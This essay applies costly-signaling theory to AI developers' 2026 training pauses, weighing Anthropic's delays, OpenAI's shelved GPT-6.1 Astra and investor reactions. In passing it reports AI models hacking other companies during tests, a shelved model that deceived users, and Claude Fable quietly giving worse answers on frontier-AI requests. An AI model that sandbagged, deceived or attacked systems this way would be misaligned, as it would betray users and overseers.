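Outsiders who can't inspect what a developer did during a pause may still learn something from its willingness to stop. Pausing means giving up sales or research time, which a careless company might refuse to do. Economists call such an action a costly signal. Whether a pause is a good signal depends on how much the developer gives up, who can see the pause, and how much the developer gains from looking careful.

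### When observers learn something from a pause

The economist Michael Spence published the standard model of signaling in 1973. In his example, employers can't tell productive workers from unproductive ones, and education makes neither kind more productive. Employers can still learn from a degree if unproductive workers find it harder to get one. When a degree costs productive workers less than the extra pay it brings, and costs unproductive workers more than that pay, only the productive workers get degrees.

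A pause can signal that a developer is careful. Suppose any developer gains an amount B from being believed careful, through customers, recruits or lighter regulation. If a pause costs a careful developer less than B and a careless one more than B, only the careful one will pause, and observers can tell them apart.

A pause can cost a careful developer less than a careless one, because the careful developer wanted to do the safety work anyway. Suppose that pausing costs any developer $120 million a week in lost sales and research. The careful developer values the repairs it makes at $70 million a week, so its net weekly cost is $50 million. The careless developer places no value on the repairs, so its net weekly cost is the full $120 million. Either developer would gain $600 million from being believed careful.

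| Length of pause | Net cost to the careful | Net cost to the careless | Who would pause to be believed | What observers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $100 million | $240 million | Both | Nothing |
| 6 weeks | $300 million | $720 million | Only the careful | Which developer is careful |
| 17 weeks | $850 million | $2,040 million | Neither | Nothing, since nobody pauses |

If an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless, a two-week pause should not change that estimate, because a careless developer would also accept a pause that short. The pause may still have allowed useful repairs. In this example, a pause must last more than five weeks to distinguish a careful developer from a careless one, and a careful developer would not pause for more than 12 weeks just to be believed.

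A pause is useful evidence that a developer is careful, but far from proof, because careless developers may pause too. If nine in ten careful developers and three in ten careless ones would make a certain pause, an observer who had thought a developer equally likely to be careful or careless should raise the chance that it is careful to 75 percent after seeing the pause.

How much a developer gains from being thought careful also changes. If a reputation for care is worth $1 billion to a developer about to sell shares, even a careless developer would accept a six-week pause to get it. Only a pause of more than about eight weeks would then be evidence that the developer is careful.

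The example assumes that observers can see the pause. If they see only an announcement, a careless developer could announce a pause, keep working and lose nothing unless somebody exposed it. Suppose exposure would cost it $3 billion. With a 10 percent chance of exposure, the expected cost of lying is $300 million, half of what it gains by being believed. The chance would have to exceed 20 percent to deter the lie.

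*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), which applied signalling theory to AI developers, argues that a signal works only if the community gives it the intended meaning. Companies and reporters use "pause" to mean a stopped training run, a delayed start or a postponed product, so two observers can draw quite different conclusions from the same announcement.

### Four kinds of cost

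Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the theory to AI policy in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University. They define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. This definition fits only some of the signals they describe, because their list also includes costs that the sender bears whether or not it backs down, just as Spence's workers pay for their education whatever they do afterwards.

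The list matches one by the political scientist Kai Quek, whose *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) sorts costs by when the sender incurs them and whether its later conduct can change them.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of later conduct | An example from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | The sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
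| Sunk | At the start | None | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment | Over time | None | Continued accounting for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible | At the start | The sender can earn some of the cost back | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

Quek also tested how persuasive each kind is. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about an invented country that threatened war over a piece of territory. The threat had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and participants rated how likely the country was to carry it out. For three of the four kinds, a high cost made the threat more believable than one with no cost, but a low cost did not. Reducible costs made the threat more believable even when they were low.

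A threat of war is very different from a promise of caution, so the experiment is only loosely relevant to AI companies. Still, if people judge developers in a similar way, a short pause may add little to a developer's credibility unless the developer uses it to do something that makes caution easier later, such as building a secure computing cluster.

### The first Claude and the dispute at OpenAI

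*Decoding Intentions* used Anthropic's delay of the first Claude as an example of instalment costs. Anthropic held the model back until another company had released a similarly capable product. *Decoding Intentions* argued that this showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's launch appeared to have set off. Anthropic gave up customers and revenue for as long as it waited and could not recover them later. Amodei gave a different reason for the delay, doubts about the model's safety, but Anthropic could have had both reasons.

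Few outsiders seem to have known about the delay while it lasted, which limited its value as a signal. CSET's paper did a good deal to make it known, about a year after ChatGPT's launch.

Toner was then on OpenAI's board, and the comparison was unflattering to OpenAI. The press reported that Altman objected to the paper and tried to have her removed. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The quarrel over the paper was part of the background, but it was not the reason the board gave. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board. Her defenders replied that she had written as a CSET researcher, and that the paper was meant to help policymakers judge companies' intentions, not to tell companies what to do.

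Some observers seem to have read a lasting policy into the delay. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released models that it described as advancing the frontier, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and the post says the company never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. Whatever Anthropic's leaders said in private, the delay itself could not be evidence of a lasting policy. An instalment cost shows what a company is willing to give up while it bears that cost, and Anthropic stopped bearing it when it released Claude.

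### Two weeks, six weeks and a shelved model

Most real signals combine several kinds of cost, as Quek points out for military mobilisation, and three of the 2026 pauses did too.

| Pause | Tying hands | Sunk | Instalment | Reducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week RL pause | Hardly any | Two weeks of lost training | More monitoring afterwards | Security work that later runs can use |
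| Anthropic's six-week postponement | A public start month and a legal filing | The weeks lost before the announcement | The remaining weeks and the transferred staff | Better protection for model weights |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Some pressure to hold successors to the same standard | Preparations for a launch that never happened | Sales lost until the successor arrived | Work reused in the successor |

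OpenAI announced the two-week pause after it had ended, so the announcement did not commit the company to anything. It showed observers that OpenAI had accepted a delay, but that alone did not assure them that it would do so again. The signal was weaker still because OpenAI's agents had just attacked another company, and even a developer that did not care about safety might have stopped for two weeks to calm regulators and customers.

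Anthropic's postponement binds the company more firmly, because it named a month and told investors about a delay. But the commitment constrains timing more than the quality of safeguards. Anthropic could start training in January with mediocre safeguards and still keep its word about the six weeks, because it alone judges whether its progress is satisfactory.

Including the training bill overstates what a developer loses by shelving a model. OpenAI had already paid to train GPT-6.1 Astra when it decided not to release it. By shelving the model, it lost such things as sales in the weeks before GPT-6.2 Astra. It also had the embarrassment of admitting what had gone wrong, though releasing a model that deceived its users might have been more embarrassing.

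OpenAI may not have meant its decision as a signal, since the public learned of it from the Wall Street Journal. CSET notes that signals can be unintentional. An unplanned disclosure may be more informative than a planned one, because the company had less opportunity to tailor it to an audience.

### The charge of public relations

Tech Trenches makes the most detailed case that Anthropic's latest delay is publicity, and each part of it fits the signaling model. Outsiders saw neither the original starting date nor any sign of the actual one, so they can't be sure that Anthropic gave anything up. Its products kept shipping, which protected its revenue. Its warnings also tended to come near a product launch or a financing event, when a reputation for care is most valuable. If all this is right, Anthropic gave up little and stood to gain a lot, and a careless company would have done the same.

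The most striking sequence of events came in June. The Next Web reports that Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock-market listing on 1 June, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, and published a paper on a coordinated slowdown on 5 June (4 June according to Tech Trenches). Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public just over a week after the filing, having earlier called models of that class too dangerous.

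Researchers and developers soon criticized the new model for another reason. According to a paragraph they found in its 319-page system card, Fable would quietly give worse answers to requests related to cutting-edge AI development. Anthropic could defend this as a way to slow dangerous research, but it would also hamper competitors.

A developer that calls its model too dangerous to release also advertises the model's power. This publicity makes a pause cheaper for both careful and careless companies. If the publicity were worth $200 million in the earlier example, a six-week pause would cost the careless developer $520 million. That is less than the $600 million it gains by being believed, so it would pause too, and a pause would no longer show which developer is careful.

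Tech Trenches admits that it can't prove anyone timed the announcements. Between September and November, Anthropic released four sets of models, published its prospectus and listed its shares. All but four of the 91 days in those months fell within 11 days of one of these events. Almost any announcement that autumn would have looked well timed, so the dates of the two essays are very weak evidence of a plan.

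The listing deserves more suspicion than a routine product launch, but the timing is evidence against a scheme to raise the offering price. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and published the essay 12 days later. It might still have cared about the share price after the offering. According to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026), holders of as many as 303 million restricted securities might be able to sell from 15 December.

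Tech Trenches also objects that Anthropic presented the same delay to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership. This is a fair complaint about tone, but the disclosure to investors makes the delay more believable. Before the share sale, Anthropic had a reason to play down anything that might slow its growth. If it had invented the delay to impress the public, it would have alarmed potential buyers and lied to them in a legal document.

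The chance of a whistleblower makes lying about a pause riskier. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that Anthropic wouldn't fake a pause now, because it would lose trust for a very minor gain. He made an exception for a company that might be only months from superintelligence. That exception also follows from the model, since such a company would risk the same penalty for a much larger gain. Pauses with higher stakes may therefore require more trust than a six-week delay in 2026.

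The staff transfers are harder to dismiss than the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the first employees moved to safety work will stay there "indefinitely", and that several senior leaders are among those now following them. All of these employees know what they are working on. A careless company would also lose more from the transfers than a careful one, because it would be giving up research it wanted for work it didn't value. But "indefinitely" doesn't commit Anthropic to keeping people in safety work, and it could move them back without announcing it.

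These replies make it unlikely that Anthropic invented the delay, but they are weaker evidence that it was expensive. The sceptics have the better argument about the expense, because the company kept selling its models and doing most of its research.

### How one pause can do both jobs

In the earlier example, a pause is an informative signal because of the safety work done during it, so calling it a signal doesn't imply that the work is only for show. The pause costs the careful developer less only because that developer values the repairs. If both developers just waited, each would lose $120 million a week, and the length of a pause would not show which one was careful. An idle pause is a poor safety measure, and it is also a poor signal unless careful developers differ from careless ones in some other way, such as valuing their reputation more.

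OpenAI used its September pause to repair weaknesses in its research environment, and two months later cited it as evidence of its seriousness. Taking credit for the repairs did not make them less useful. In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI doesn't appear to have given a figure, so readers have to take its word for the cost as well as for the pause.

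Sending a signal and improving safety can still conflict. Announcing a pause early on lets outsiders follow it, but may also alert attackers to a flaw that engineers haven't fixed. A developer that wants attention will prefer a pause that is easy to describe, such as a whole number of weeks on a famous model, while engineers may need a less round number of days on a little-known system. A pause can also improve safety without sending any signal. Anthropic's extra week of tests on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have done so, since the public didn't know about it at the time.

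### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei thinks that visible restraint changes what rivals do, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". Many candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

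Unlike in Spence's model, rivals only have to believe that the practice helps Anthropic hire, not that Anthropic is careful. A company could copy a safety practice for purely commercial reasons, and the public would still benefit if the company actually followed it.

Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care about them. His larger objection is that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

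The best evidence for Amodei's claim is that OpenAI followed Anthropic in admitting embedded evaluators, though on narrower terms. The evidence that developers copy each other's pauses is weaker. OpenAI stopped some of its training in the summer because of how its own agents behaved, months before Anthropic announced its late start to pretraining. OpenAI's limited release of Astra's hacking abilities resembled Anthropic's handling of Mythos, but OpenAI's own policy already required strong safeguards for such a model.

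Amodei supports his account with his own experience of recruiting and seems to have published no figures. A better test would compare how often rivals copied several practices that Anthropic publicized with how often they copied ones it adopted without publicity.

### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.86 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. The often-quoted figure of 7 percent covers only the start of trading. According to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* (2026), the shares had closed at $91.88 on the previous Friday and opened 5.2 percent higher on the Monday, at $96.62. They closed that day at $106.45. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite, a broad index of shares on the same exchange, gained 1.45 percent.

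Economists would use an event study to find out how much of this rise came from the announcement. They first estimate how a share normally moves with the market, usually from several months of prices. This gives an expected return for the day of the news:

expected return = *a* + *b* × market return

Here *a* is the share's usual drift and *b* is its sensitivity to the market. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected return. The economists then compare the abnormal return with the share's ordinary unexplained movements to see whether chance could have produced it.

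If *a* was zero, the abnormal return was 14.4 percentage points if Anthropic's shares normally moved one for one with the Nasdaq, and 13.0 points if they normally moved twice as much. The Nasdaq's gain therefore explains very little of the rise in Anthropic's shares.

The next step fails because Anthropic had been listed for only six trading days. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) reports that the shares fell 26.5 percent in the first four days after the listing and gained about 11 percent on the Friday before the essay. A 14 percent move is not remarkable if unexplained moves of 10 percent are ordinary for this share.

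*Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes the rise in Anthropic's stock mainly to other news that day, namely rumours of a breakthrough in encryption and a Reuters report that Anthropic was preparing an announcement about it. The company released four research papers on cryptography the same day, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic Stock Surges Nearly 9%, Reaches New All-Time High*. AI shares in general were also recovering from a steep fall.

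Index funds were a further complication, since they had to buy the shares by the close of trading for the MSCI addition. Other investors could buy earlier that day or month to sell to the funds, because the addition had been public since at least 20 November, as 东方财富网's *MSCI将于12月1日把Anthropic纳入大盘股指数* (2026) shows. The shares were already up more than 3 percent before the market opened on 30 November, which EconoTimes linked to the index change.

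Economists can't simply subtract a standard index effect either. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that SpaceX fell nearly 7 percent on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July. Economists would do better to examine prices minute by minute around the essay's publication and compare Anthropic with other companies that MSCI added at the same time. Even then, the effects of the essay and the encryption rumours would be hard to separate if both reached investors within the same hour.

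Investors had also known about a delay since the prospectus of 26 October, so in theory the share price on 27 November already reflected it, and only the new details could have moved the shares. October would have been a better time to measure the reaction, but Anthropic wasn't listed yet.

The delay's effect on Anthropic's share price may be too small to detect. Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter was $16.96 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, which works out to about $7.8 billion in six weeks. The company was worth about $1.2 trillion on 27 November, judging by the market value that MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) gives for 3 December. If the delay had wiped out six weeks of revenue, the loss would have been about 0.65 percent of that value. A lost lead could cost more in the long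 run, but an effect of 1 or 2 percent would still be undetectable among daily price moves of 10 percent.

Commentators disagreed on whether the delay was good news. MarketBeat listed it as neutral in one of its two notes that day, because better safeguards might support trust in the company, and as negative in the other. A Chinese market report, 中财网's *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), counted Amodei's safety proposals among the reasons for the rise in Anthropic's share price.

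Even if the essay did cause the 7 percent rise, that wouldn't support Tech Trenches' conclusion that investors did not see the delay as a cost. A successful signal costs the careful developer less than it gains by being believed. In the earlier example, the six-week pause costs $300 million and earns $600 million, so the company's value should rise by $300 million despite the cost. Nor would a fall show that investors doubted the company's care, because they might believe it is careful and still prefer a faster one.

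### What rivals did next

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's essay. The statement's main proposal, that developers prove their safeguards at each capability threshold, resembles one of his. Tech Trenches describes the two publications as more like a chorus than the consensus readers might take them for.

OpenAI was probably not just reacting to the essay. Altman was already using nearly the same words about human control by 4 November, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026). He had also supported Amodei's first call for a slower pace in September.

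OpenAI offered to publish its models' progress on perplexity rather than announce a matching delay. It considers these figures commercially sensitive. If it keeps publishing them, it will bear an instalment cost, because rivals will see how fast it is improving. Outsiders might also be able to see a long pause in the figures, which could be more useful to them than another promise.

OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the company's argument that shared standards would keep cautious developers from being put "at a competitive disadvantage". This makes it difficult to use a pause to influence rivals, who might copy the restraint but also learn from the announcement that they have six weeks to catch up. Unless laboratories have some way to check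 on each other, rivals may find that information more useful than the example of restraint.

Google did not visibly slow down. It announced its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, 18 days after Amodei's first essay. Business Today reported that access was restricted at first. This might reflect caution, but companies also limit early access for ordinary reasons such as a shortage of computing power.

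Zuckerberg presented Meta's delay of Muse as a free choice and as proof that the industry need not slow down together. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* notes that Meta disclosed on 5 August that Muse had hacked another company during a test. If that incident contributed to the delay, Meta had less choice than Zuckerberg implied, and the delay is weaker evidence of the company's character.

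By early December, no rival was known to have copied Anthropic's late start to pretraining, but only a few days had passed since the essay, and some still might.

### Governments and safety groups

The US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic had earlier held back Mythos, but the government evidently did not regard that as sufficient assurance. Officials may care more about who can get the model than about whether its developer means well.

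Governments can also use a company's cautious statements against it, as Florida did in its motion to halt the development of ChatGPT. A developer that talks about the need to slow down may therefore constrain itself more than it intended, which could make other companies more guarded in what they say.

The White House accord of 29 September followed Amodei's first essay by 17 days. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and he welcomes the government's new channel for reporting AI incidents to China. But by then several developers had disclosed break-ins by their models, and those incidents might have led to the same measures without the essay. No government is known to have changed a rule because of the November delay.

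Some advocates of a longer pause care most about how China would interpret it. Lifland favours an American pause partly to "signal seriousness to China". A delay at one company is a much weaker signal, because Chinese officials can't infer American policy from it. Amodei's essay also gave them a mixed message, because it combined a model's delay with his insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first. CSET warns that signals can contradict one another when combined, and that officials may misread them without enough context.

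By the day of its listing, Anthropic had held back Mythos, halted some of its training and let in outside evaluators. Its pauses had not won over many safety groups, which have perhaps watched the company more closely than anyone. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, Nolan reports, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety, spoke to them.

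Reactions to the November essay were somewhat warmer. Lifland called it a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. A commenter on the LessWrong post thought the head of a leading AI company stating his concerns so openly was worth celebrating. A longer delay of the same kind is unlikely to satisfy the harsher critics. A costly signal can help convince people that a company is more careful than its rivals, but many of these critics doubt that even the most careful company can build such systems safely at the present pace.
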